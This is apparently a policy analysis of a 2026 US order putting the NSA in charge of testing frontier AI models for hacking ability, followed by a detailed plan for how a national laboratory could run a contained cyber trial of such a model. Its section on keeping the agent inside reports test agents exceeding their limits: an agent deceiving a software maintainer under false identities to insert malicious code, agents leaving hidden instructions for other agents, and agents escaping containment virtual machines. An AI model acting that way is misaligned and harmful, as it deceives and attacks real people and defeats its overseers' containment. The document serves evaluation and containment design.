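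The order is also not entirely clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Read literally, it has the NSA director decide where to set the threshold, while a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model meets the definition. DiMolfetta and most of the order's critics think the director makes both decisions, which is probably what the drafters intended.

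### What became public after August 1

The White House said the lead agencies met their deadline, but it did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified, though the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, talks on the next steps were under way.

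On August 4, the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers.

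Leaving out open-weight models creates a large gap. A company that finds a problem in a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, Sandia or Idaho could download them and test the model against an emulated power system without joining the NSA's programme or reaching an agreement with the developer, but by then the test could only warn defenders.

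The public does not know who runs the tests. The order gives the NSA control of the threshold but does not say who should do the testing. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to AI companies but did not say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

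It is also not public whether any national laboratory takes part. The NSA could have borrowed staff or a cyber range from one, through the TRAINS task force or a separate agreement, without announcing it. But nothing in the order or in officials' statements about the framework suggests that it did.

The NSA has also worked openly with the Commerce Department. In October, the NSA, Commerce's NIST and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices drew on the Commerce center's experience of testing frontier models securely. DOE did not join them in publishing the practices, although NIST had signed an agreement in August with DOE's Office of Science for AI work under the Genesis Mission. That office does not oversee the Idaho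 or Sandia laboratories.

In December, the NSA urged the agencies that run national security systems to strengthen their encryption, after AI companies had made discoveries that could weaken it (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The NSA does not appear to have published the result of any test under the June order.

### The case for the NSA

The best argument for testing at the NSA is that the agency knows how real intrusions work. It breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American military ones, so its staff can judge whether a model's success on a cyber range, which cannot fully reproduce such networks, would matter against a real opponent. According to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta cites, the NSA has already used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China,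 Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The NSA's expertise is therefore a reason to give it the main benchmark. It is a weaker reason to give it the tests on control systems, because engineers at Idaho National Laboratory probably know more about physical damage.

Supporters also say that the work needs secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and a company could train its model on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Semafor's columnist added that the tests could give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances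 are a weaker reason to choose the NSA over the weapons laboratories, whose staff also have them.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in August that ordinary regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and called for a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information. This is a reason to prefer a voluntary programme to a law, but it doesn't help much in deciding which agency should run the programme, since CAISI had also tested models before release without new regulation.

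### The case against one secret judge

The main objection is that the NSA has too much control over the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, argues that one official both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert validates the decision, so nobody is in a position to catch a mistake.

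Mistakes are likely in this kind of work. AISI made one with the router on its Zero Energy range but published the error, so readers could allow for it. A similar fault in a classified benchmark might lead the NSA to set the wrong threshold, and a developer who disagreed with the result would have no way to discover the fault.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details of the test should stay classified. But it argues that the government should publish the kinds of capability that make a model "covered", the standard of evidence and how the NSA director reaches a decision. The White House could publish these rules without revealing any target networks or attack techniques.

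The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges, because it wants to use them. An agency that hopes to exploit a flaw found by a model may be slower to tell the companies whose products contain it. An existing government process for weighing such disclosures can reduce this risk, but a tester without an offensive mission would not face it. The NSA's parent department is also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military uses of its AI. Anthropic still commented on the draft framework, so the dispute has not ended its cooperation.

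Critics also doubt that the programme is voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that a developer can decline the programme but not the label, according to Breaking Defense. This objection is weaker for an unreleased model, which the NSA cannot benchmark unless the developer provides it, and stronger once a model is on sale, because the NSA can then test it as any other customer could.

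*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that companies now need permission in practice. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch.

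OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government influenced that launch. The evidence of a link to the NSA's tests is weaker, because the export controls rest on different powers and the framework did not exist yet. Still, a developer deciding whether to hand over its next model would remember both cases. The administration has since lifted the restrictions on Anthropic.

The Congressional Research Service warned that developers may not take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find every danger. It also warned that a federal collection of sensitive details about AI models would attract hackers. Kaushik raised a similar concern about FASST.

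### A proposal for outside assessors

On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors, working between AI developers and government agencies. Cleared officials would still make the final decisions. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies approve cloud services after an independent assessor has checked them.

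The proposal names four centers:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

All four work under Defense Department contracts, and none is a DOE laboratory. According to the proposal, they have secure facilities, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and existing relationships with the agencies that Trump's order put in charge. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time and resources, but Liu considers it manageable because the contracts and staff are already in place.

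This would fix only part of the problem. The four centers would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays them and includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to tell the department that its benchmark is wrong. They could still catch technical errors, since a second team that repeats a test will often notice a misconfigured network.

Most of the reasons for choosing these centers also apply to the national laboratories. Sixteen of the 17 are the same legal type of organization, and the weapons laboratories have secure facilities and cleared staff. The laboratories would be more independent of the NSA because they answer to a different department, but less independent of the companies, several of which support DOE's Genesis Mission. The Defense Department would also need DOE's agreement to appoint them. A sensible compromise would be to give the control-system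 tests to one laboratory and the rest to a Defense Department center.

The order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early. The second part of the proposal would have NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, so that a utility, for example, could find out how to qualify.

### Congress in 2026

Several lawmakers tried to strengthen the Commerce Department's role that summer. Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research again. He also praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and did not ask for the agency to give up its role.

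On June 25, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, at least twice what Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the figure insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase.

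The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As a single bill, it could have gone to eight committees, so they split it up. By mid-September, 11 of the resulting bills had cleared the Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor.

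The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Companies that train the most powerful models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organizations. The bill would not put the NSA or DOE in charge of these reviews. The national laboratories would be an awkward choice as reviewers because of the limits on their outside work.

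Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December, but he and Trahan disagreed about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later, she had not published the new text. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also require audits of companies that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

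In the Senate, the stalled talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar also centered on the Commerce Department.

One House bill would make the NSA's role compulsory. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give the NSA access to their models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no such time limit, so this one would be easier on companies in that respect, but it would be much stricter about what happens after a bad result.

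The reviews would also cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would probably need NNSA's advice on radiological weapons, but MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention any requirement to consult DOE.

Another House proposal, the BRIDGE AI Act by the California Republican Vince Fong, would have CISA pilot a programme to recruit AI specialists from the national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. This could bring some of the laboratories' knowledge into CISA, one of the NSA's partners under the June order, but the bill would not give the laboratories any tests to run.

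After the November elections, Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but thought the scope and timing of any law were uncertain while Trump could veto it. Democrats also had not settled how Congress would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, had not taken a position on a joint House-Senate committee.

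## What a cyber trial of a frontier model at a laboratory would take

The June 2026 order gives the national laboratories no role in cyber testing, but it does not stop an AI developer from taking a model to one of them. Suppose a company does this a few weeks before launching a new model, to find out whether the model could break into an electric utility's office network, reach the control systems from there and cut off customers' power. The laboratory has a physical test site, an emulated copy of it and isolated networks. No laboratory appears to have announced a trial like this, but most of the steps can be worked out from DOE's contract rules and the UK AI Security Institute's experience.

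### The contract

A company can work with a national laboratory under several kinds of contract. In a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), both sides contribute to a project. The laboratory can offer staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company. The company must contribute more than money, according to Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory. In a Strategic Partnership Project (SPP), the laboratory does a defined piece of work for a paying client. In an Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), the client signs with the contractor that runs the laboratory. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about ACT* explains that the contractor can take on risks that the government cannot. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found that DOE created ACT because critics thought the two older contracts were too complicated and slow. DOE made ACT permanent in 2017.

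A product test looks most like an SPP, because the company wants a service. But a developer that also supplies engineers and a version of the model without safeguards contributes more than money, so a CRADA could fit too.

DOE replaced its CRADA rules on August 5, 2026. DOE (2026) requires that the work benefit the laboratory's missions and not harm the DOE programmes already there. A trial on power equipment at Idaho would easily meet the first condition, but a trial on an ordinary office network would be harder to justify. Unless a DOE contracting officer approves an exception, the company must also protect the government and the contractor against liability claims arising from the agreement. This could be the hardest clause to negotiate, because a developer might accept it for its own mistakes but would probably object to paying for damage by a model that escaped from a network the laboratory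 had built.

The order sets no usual length for a CRADA, so the two sides would have to choose one. The contract would have to cover more than the days of testing, because the laboratory needs months beforehand to prepare and may want to test a later version of the model.

The time needed to approve the contract matters more than the contract's length. A contracting officer normally reviews each CRADA, but can instead approve a "master scope of work" in advance. The laboratory can then start any project that fits it without individual approval. A laboratory that expects to receive models at short notice would need such an arrangement. Using it for classified work requires separate permission from DOE's security officials.

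Payment should not be an obstacle for a large AI company. Idaho National Laboratory's *Quick Reference to Partnering* (2023) says that an SPP client must either pay the full cost in advance or start with a reserve covering at least 60 days of expected costs. Some laboratories ask for 90 days. The bigger problem is that the company would be paying for a test of its own product. Another federal agency could pay the laboratory instead, which would make the result more credible, but the developer would still have to agree to provide the model.

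### Custody and clearances

Remote access would need a connection from the range to the company's servers, which is a serious drawback in a test of hacking ability. Hosting the weights at the laboratory, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI's o3, avoids that connection but makes the laboratory responsible for guarding them.

Laboratory staff could also avoid both problems by taking an emulated utility to the developer's secure site, since Sandia's emulation tools run on ordinary servers. The company would keep its model and still have the staff's knowledge of power systems. This would work only if the emulated utility contained nothing classified, and the physical equipment would have to stay behind.

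Either way, the contract should name the exact version of the model, because the laboratory's result may no longer apply if the company releases a different one. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in its development, which did better. AISI warned that later versions of the same model can noticeably change an estimate of what it can do. The developer can identify a version with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.

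Who needs a clearance depends mainly on the target. If the engineers invent a utility and use commercial equipment with publicly known weaknesses, much of the work could probably be unclassified. If they copy a real utility or use secret information about attacks, everyone who sees the design needs a clearance, possibly including the company's engineers. The laboratory could keep most of the trial unclassified by having cleared staff design only the last part of the route, near the controllers. Classification officers would still need to review the results, because a model might discover something sensitive even on a target that isn't sensitive.

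Access can also end for political reasons. AISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. In September, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was finished. Britain's AI minister later said that testing of the latest models was under way. A US laboratory is less exposed to this problem, but its contract should still include a right to retest.

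### Preparing the range

A laboratory would have to build the target before it receives the model. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The June order's early access period lasts at most 30 days, so a laboratory that started building when a developer contacted it would not finish in time.

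The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, gives a reasonable idea of the size of the job. It has four subnets, or sections of the network, and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A utility version would add a control network, controllers and a simulated grid. Engineers would have to define a final goal that a computer can check, such as a particular breaker opening and staying open for ten minutes.

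Some of the software already exists. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of ranges with tools that set up the targets, run the agents, record what they do and check evidence of success. A laboratory could use these tools but should keep its own target private, since a developer might train a model on a public one.

Next, somebody has to complete the range by hand. This confirms that the intended route works and that reaching the goal is recorded, and it provides a human completion time to compare with the model's. It also catches mistakes in the instructions, which can be dangerous. In an AISI test in July 2026, errors in some prompts led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by exceeding its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

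The laboratory should also run older models through the range before the access period begins. Their scores provide a baseline for interpreting the new model's score, and running them early leaves the whole access period for the new model.

### Keeping the agent inside

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached real systems. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached real organizations during cyber evaluations, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

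AISI's *Incident Report* describes its own case, covering 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, about 8 percent, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent used false identities to deceive the maintainer of a public software project while trying to get malicious code into it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

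AISI does not call this an escape, because it deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Some observers thought the Hugging Face incident should have made AISI more careful. Others said evaluators should not be surprised when a model they have told to hack also attacks real systems.

The agents' unauthorized actions began on July 25, but AISI noticed them only on July 28, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour. A laboratory would need someone to watch the agents during the runs and have the authority to switch them off.

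An isolated site would have prevented all 19 actions, since an agent without internet access cannot contact anyone online. For the same reason, OpenAI stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training and built a stored collection of web pages for them to use instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Cutting off internet access is not enough, though. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the new arrangement, some escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws they found, but another model may find others. A laboratory should therefore assume that an agent could escape, and should keep anything valuable out of its reach. The range and the computer running the model would need their own cables and switches, with no link to the laboratory's office or weapons networks.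 At Idaho, engineers would also have to keep a fault on the test grid from spreading to the utility that supplies it.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends limiting what agents are permitted to do, giving them login credentials that expire quickly, and practicing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. This warning applies especially to a trial in which the developer has removed those safeguards.

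Isolation makes the test less realistic, because an agent on a closed network cannot look up a manual, download a new tool or search for stolen passwords as a real attacker can. The result might therefore understate the model's ability. A local library of manuals and common tools would restore much of what is missing. Isolation may also make fairly little difference for the best models, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with the internet off.

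Isolation would also restrict access to the model. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that physically cutting off AI data centers would mean stationing research teams at each one, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the expense (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). OpenAI says complete isolation is not yet feasible because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). The weapons laboratories are in a better position because their staff already work on closed networks, but the developer's engineers would have to travel to the site to fix a problem, and outside experts could not easily take part.

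A mistake could also end the trial. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. That pause was about twice as long as the whole access period under the June order.

### How many runs are enough

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

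A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small numbers of attempts. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the limits of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 35.6 percent plus or minus 24.8 points, or about 11 to 60 percent. With 6 in 10, it gives about 31 to 83 percent. The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 percent, so both versions could have the same true success rate, for example 45 percent.

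Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37 percent of such comparisons, which is far too often to rule out luck.

The later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it was better. Counting steps as well as finishes would help to distinguish the two versions.

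Forty attempts with each version would make the comparison much clearer. If the success rates stayed at 30 and 60 percent, the intervals would be about 18 to 45 percent and 45 to 74 percent. By Fisher's test, the chance of such a gap between equally good versions would be about 1 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many attempts.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but in AISI's incident, one agent left messages and instructions in public places for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If this happened on a range, later attempts would be easier than the first, and forty runs would give much less information than forty independent ones. So the laboratory has to reset every machine and keep the copies of the range from communicating.

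### Fitting the runs into 30 days

If the laboratory wants forty runs, each run takes 20 hours (AISI's estimate for a human on The Last Ones), and staff need four hours to reset the equipment, then each run occupies the site for a day. A single physical site would need 40 days, which is longer than the access period, while ten emulated copies could finish in 4 days.

The 20 hours are only a convenient assumption, because an AI model does not work at human speed. The table also shows what the schedule would be if all runs took the median times on Zero Energy.

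| Assumed length of a run | Forty runs on one physical site | Forty runs on ten emulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 32 days | 3.2 days |
| 20 hours (human estimate for The Last Ones) | 40 days | 4 days |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy) | 78 days | 7.8 days |

Testing at the physical site would exceed the 30-day limit in all three cases. Cutting off slow runs would save time, but a 20-hour limit would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy and made the model look much weaker than it was. Testers should set the time limit and the token budget before they see any results.

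At AISI's median costs, forty runs would cost about $7,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $17,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Staff time matters more than the cost of the runs. Having two people watch around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 24 person-shifts over 4 days and 240 over 40 days.

The physical site is more realistic but allows too few runs for a good estimate of the success rate. If installing the model and checking it took ten days, there would be time for only 20 runs. If the model succeeded in 6 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would be about 15 to 52 percent.

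The laboratory could therefore use the emulated copies to measure how often the model gets from the office network to the controllers, and reserve the physical site for shorter runs that start next to the controllers. If each of these runs took 6 hours plus the reset, ten would take a little over 4 days.

A 30-day schedule would then be possible. The laboratory might spend a week installing the model and checking that it works as well as it does on the developer's own computers, four days on the emulated runs and five on the physical ones. That leaves two weeks for repeating faulty runs, reading the records and writing the report. A week for installation is optimistic, since Los Alamos needed seven months, and it assumes that the laboratory has already hosted an earlier model from the same company on the same computer.

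Ten physical runs would still be a small sample. Even if the model succeeded in all ten, its true success rate could be as low as about 72 percent. This matters less if the aim is to show that an attack is possible, because one confirmed success is enough.

### Scoring

The laboratory could score each run on how far the model got, whether it reached the final goal and whether it did anything outside its limits. Software can record most of the first two. On a physical site, sensors should confirm the result.

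Counting steps becomes difficult when a model finds its own route. The models in *AgentCyberRange* found weaknesses that the designers had not planted, and a model that uses such a weakness to skip half the steps should not score lower than one that follows the plan. Testers could instead count a few milestones that every route has to pass, such as taking over a machine on the control network.

People would still have to read the records of the runs. After its incident, AISI combined automatic scanning of the records with expert review. On a laboratory's range, the same work could show whether a success came from skill or from a fault in the set-up, like the router error on Zero Energy. The testers should decide in advance what to do with affected runs. Otherwise, they might discard only the successes that surprised them.

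The third score, for actions outside the limits, should not affect the first two. A model that breaks into the utility and also probes the monitoring system is both capable and hard to control. The developer needs to know both facts, and a combined score would hide one of them.

### The report and the deletion of the model

The developer should hear about serious findings first, while it can still delay the launch or add safeguards. If the model found a new flaw in a commercial controller, the manufacturer and the utilities using the controller might have only months to fix the flaw before an attacker could download a similar model. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. The gap is wider on cyber ranges than on short tasks, according to The Decoder,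 so attacks on whole networks may take somewhat longer to spread.

A CRADA also requires a final technical report to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The report must be marked correctly to keep sensitive parts from the public. A company can ask for commercially valuable information to be protected for up to 30 years, but it has to justify the request. An SPP would have other terms, so the two sides should agree before the trial on which results they will publish. At a minimum, the public version could give the model's version, the number of runs, the time limit, the token budget and the success rate with its interval, none of which would help an attacker much.

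Deleting the model's files may leave copies of the weights in backups, in temporary storage and on the drives of any computer that loaded them. The simplest solution is to keep the model on a small set of drives, make no backups and destroy the drives at the end of the trial while a representative of the company watches. The drives would cost the laboratory little compared with the value of the weights.

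Once the laboratory no longer has the weights, it cannot repeat the trial if someone finds a fault in the range. It should therefore keep the range, the scaffold, the records and the hash of the weights. The company would keep the same version of the model for an agreed period, so that the two could repeat the trial if they disagreed about the result.

The trial's records may contain a working attack on a power company, so they need as much protection as the model's weights. The developer has good reason to want the records, since they show which requests its safeguards should block, but it could also use them to train a model that is better at hacking. The contract should say whether that is allowed.
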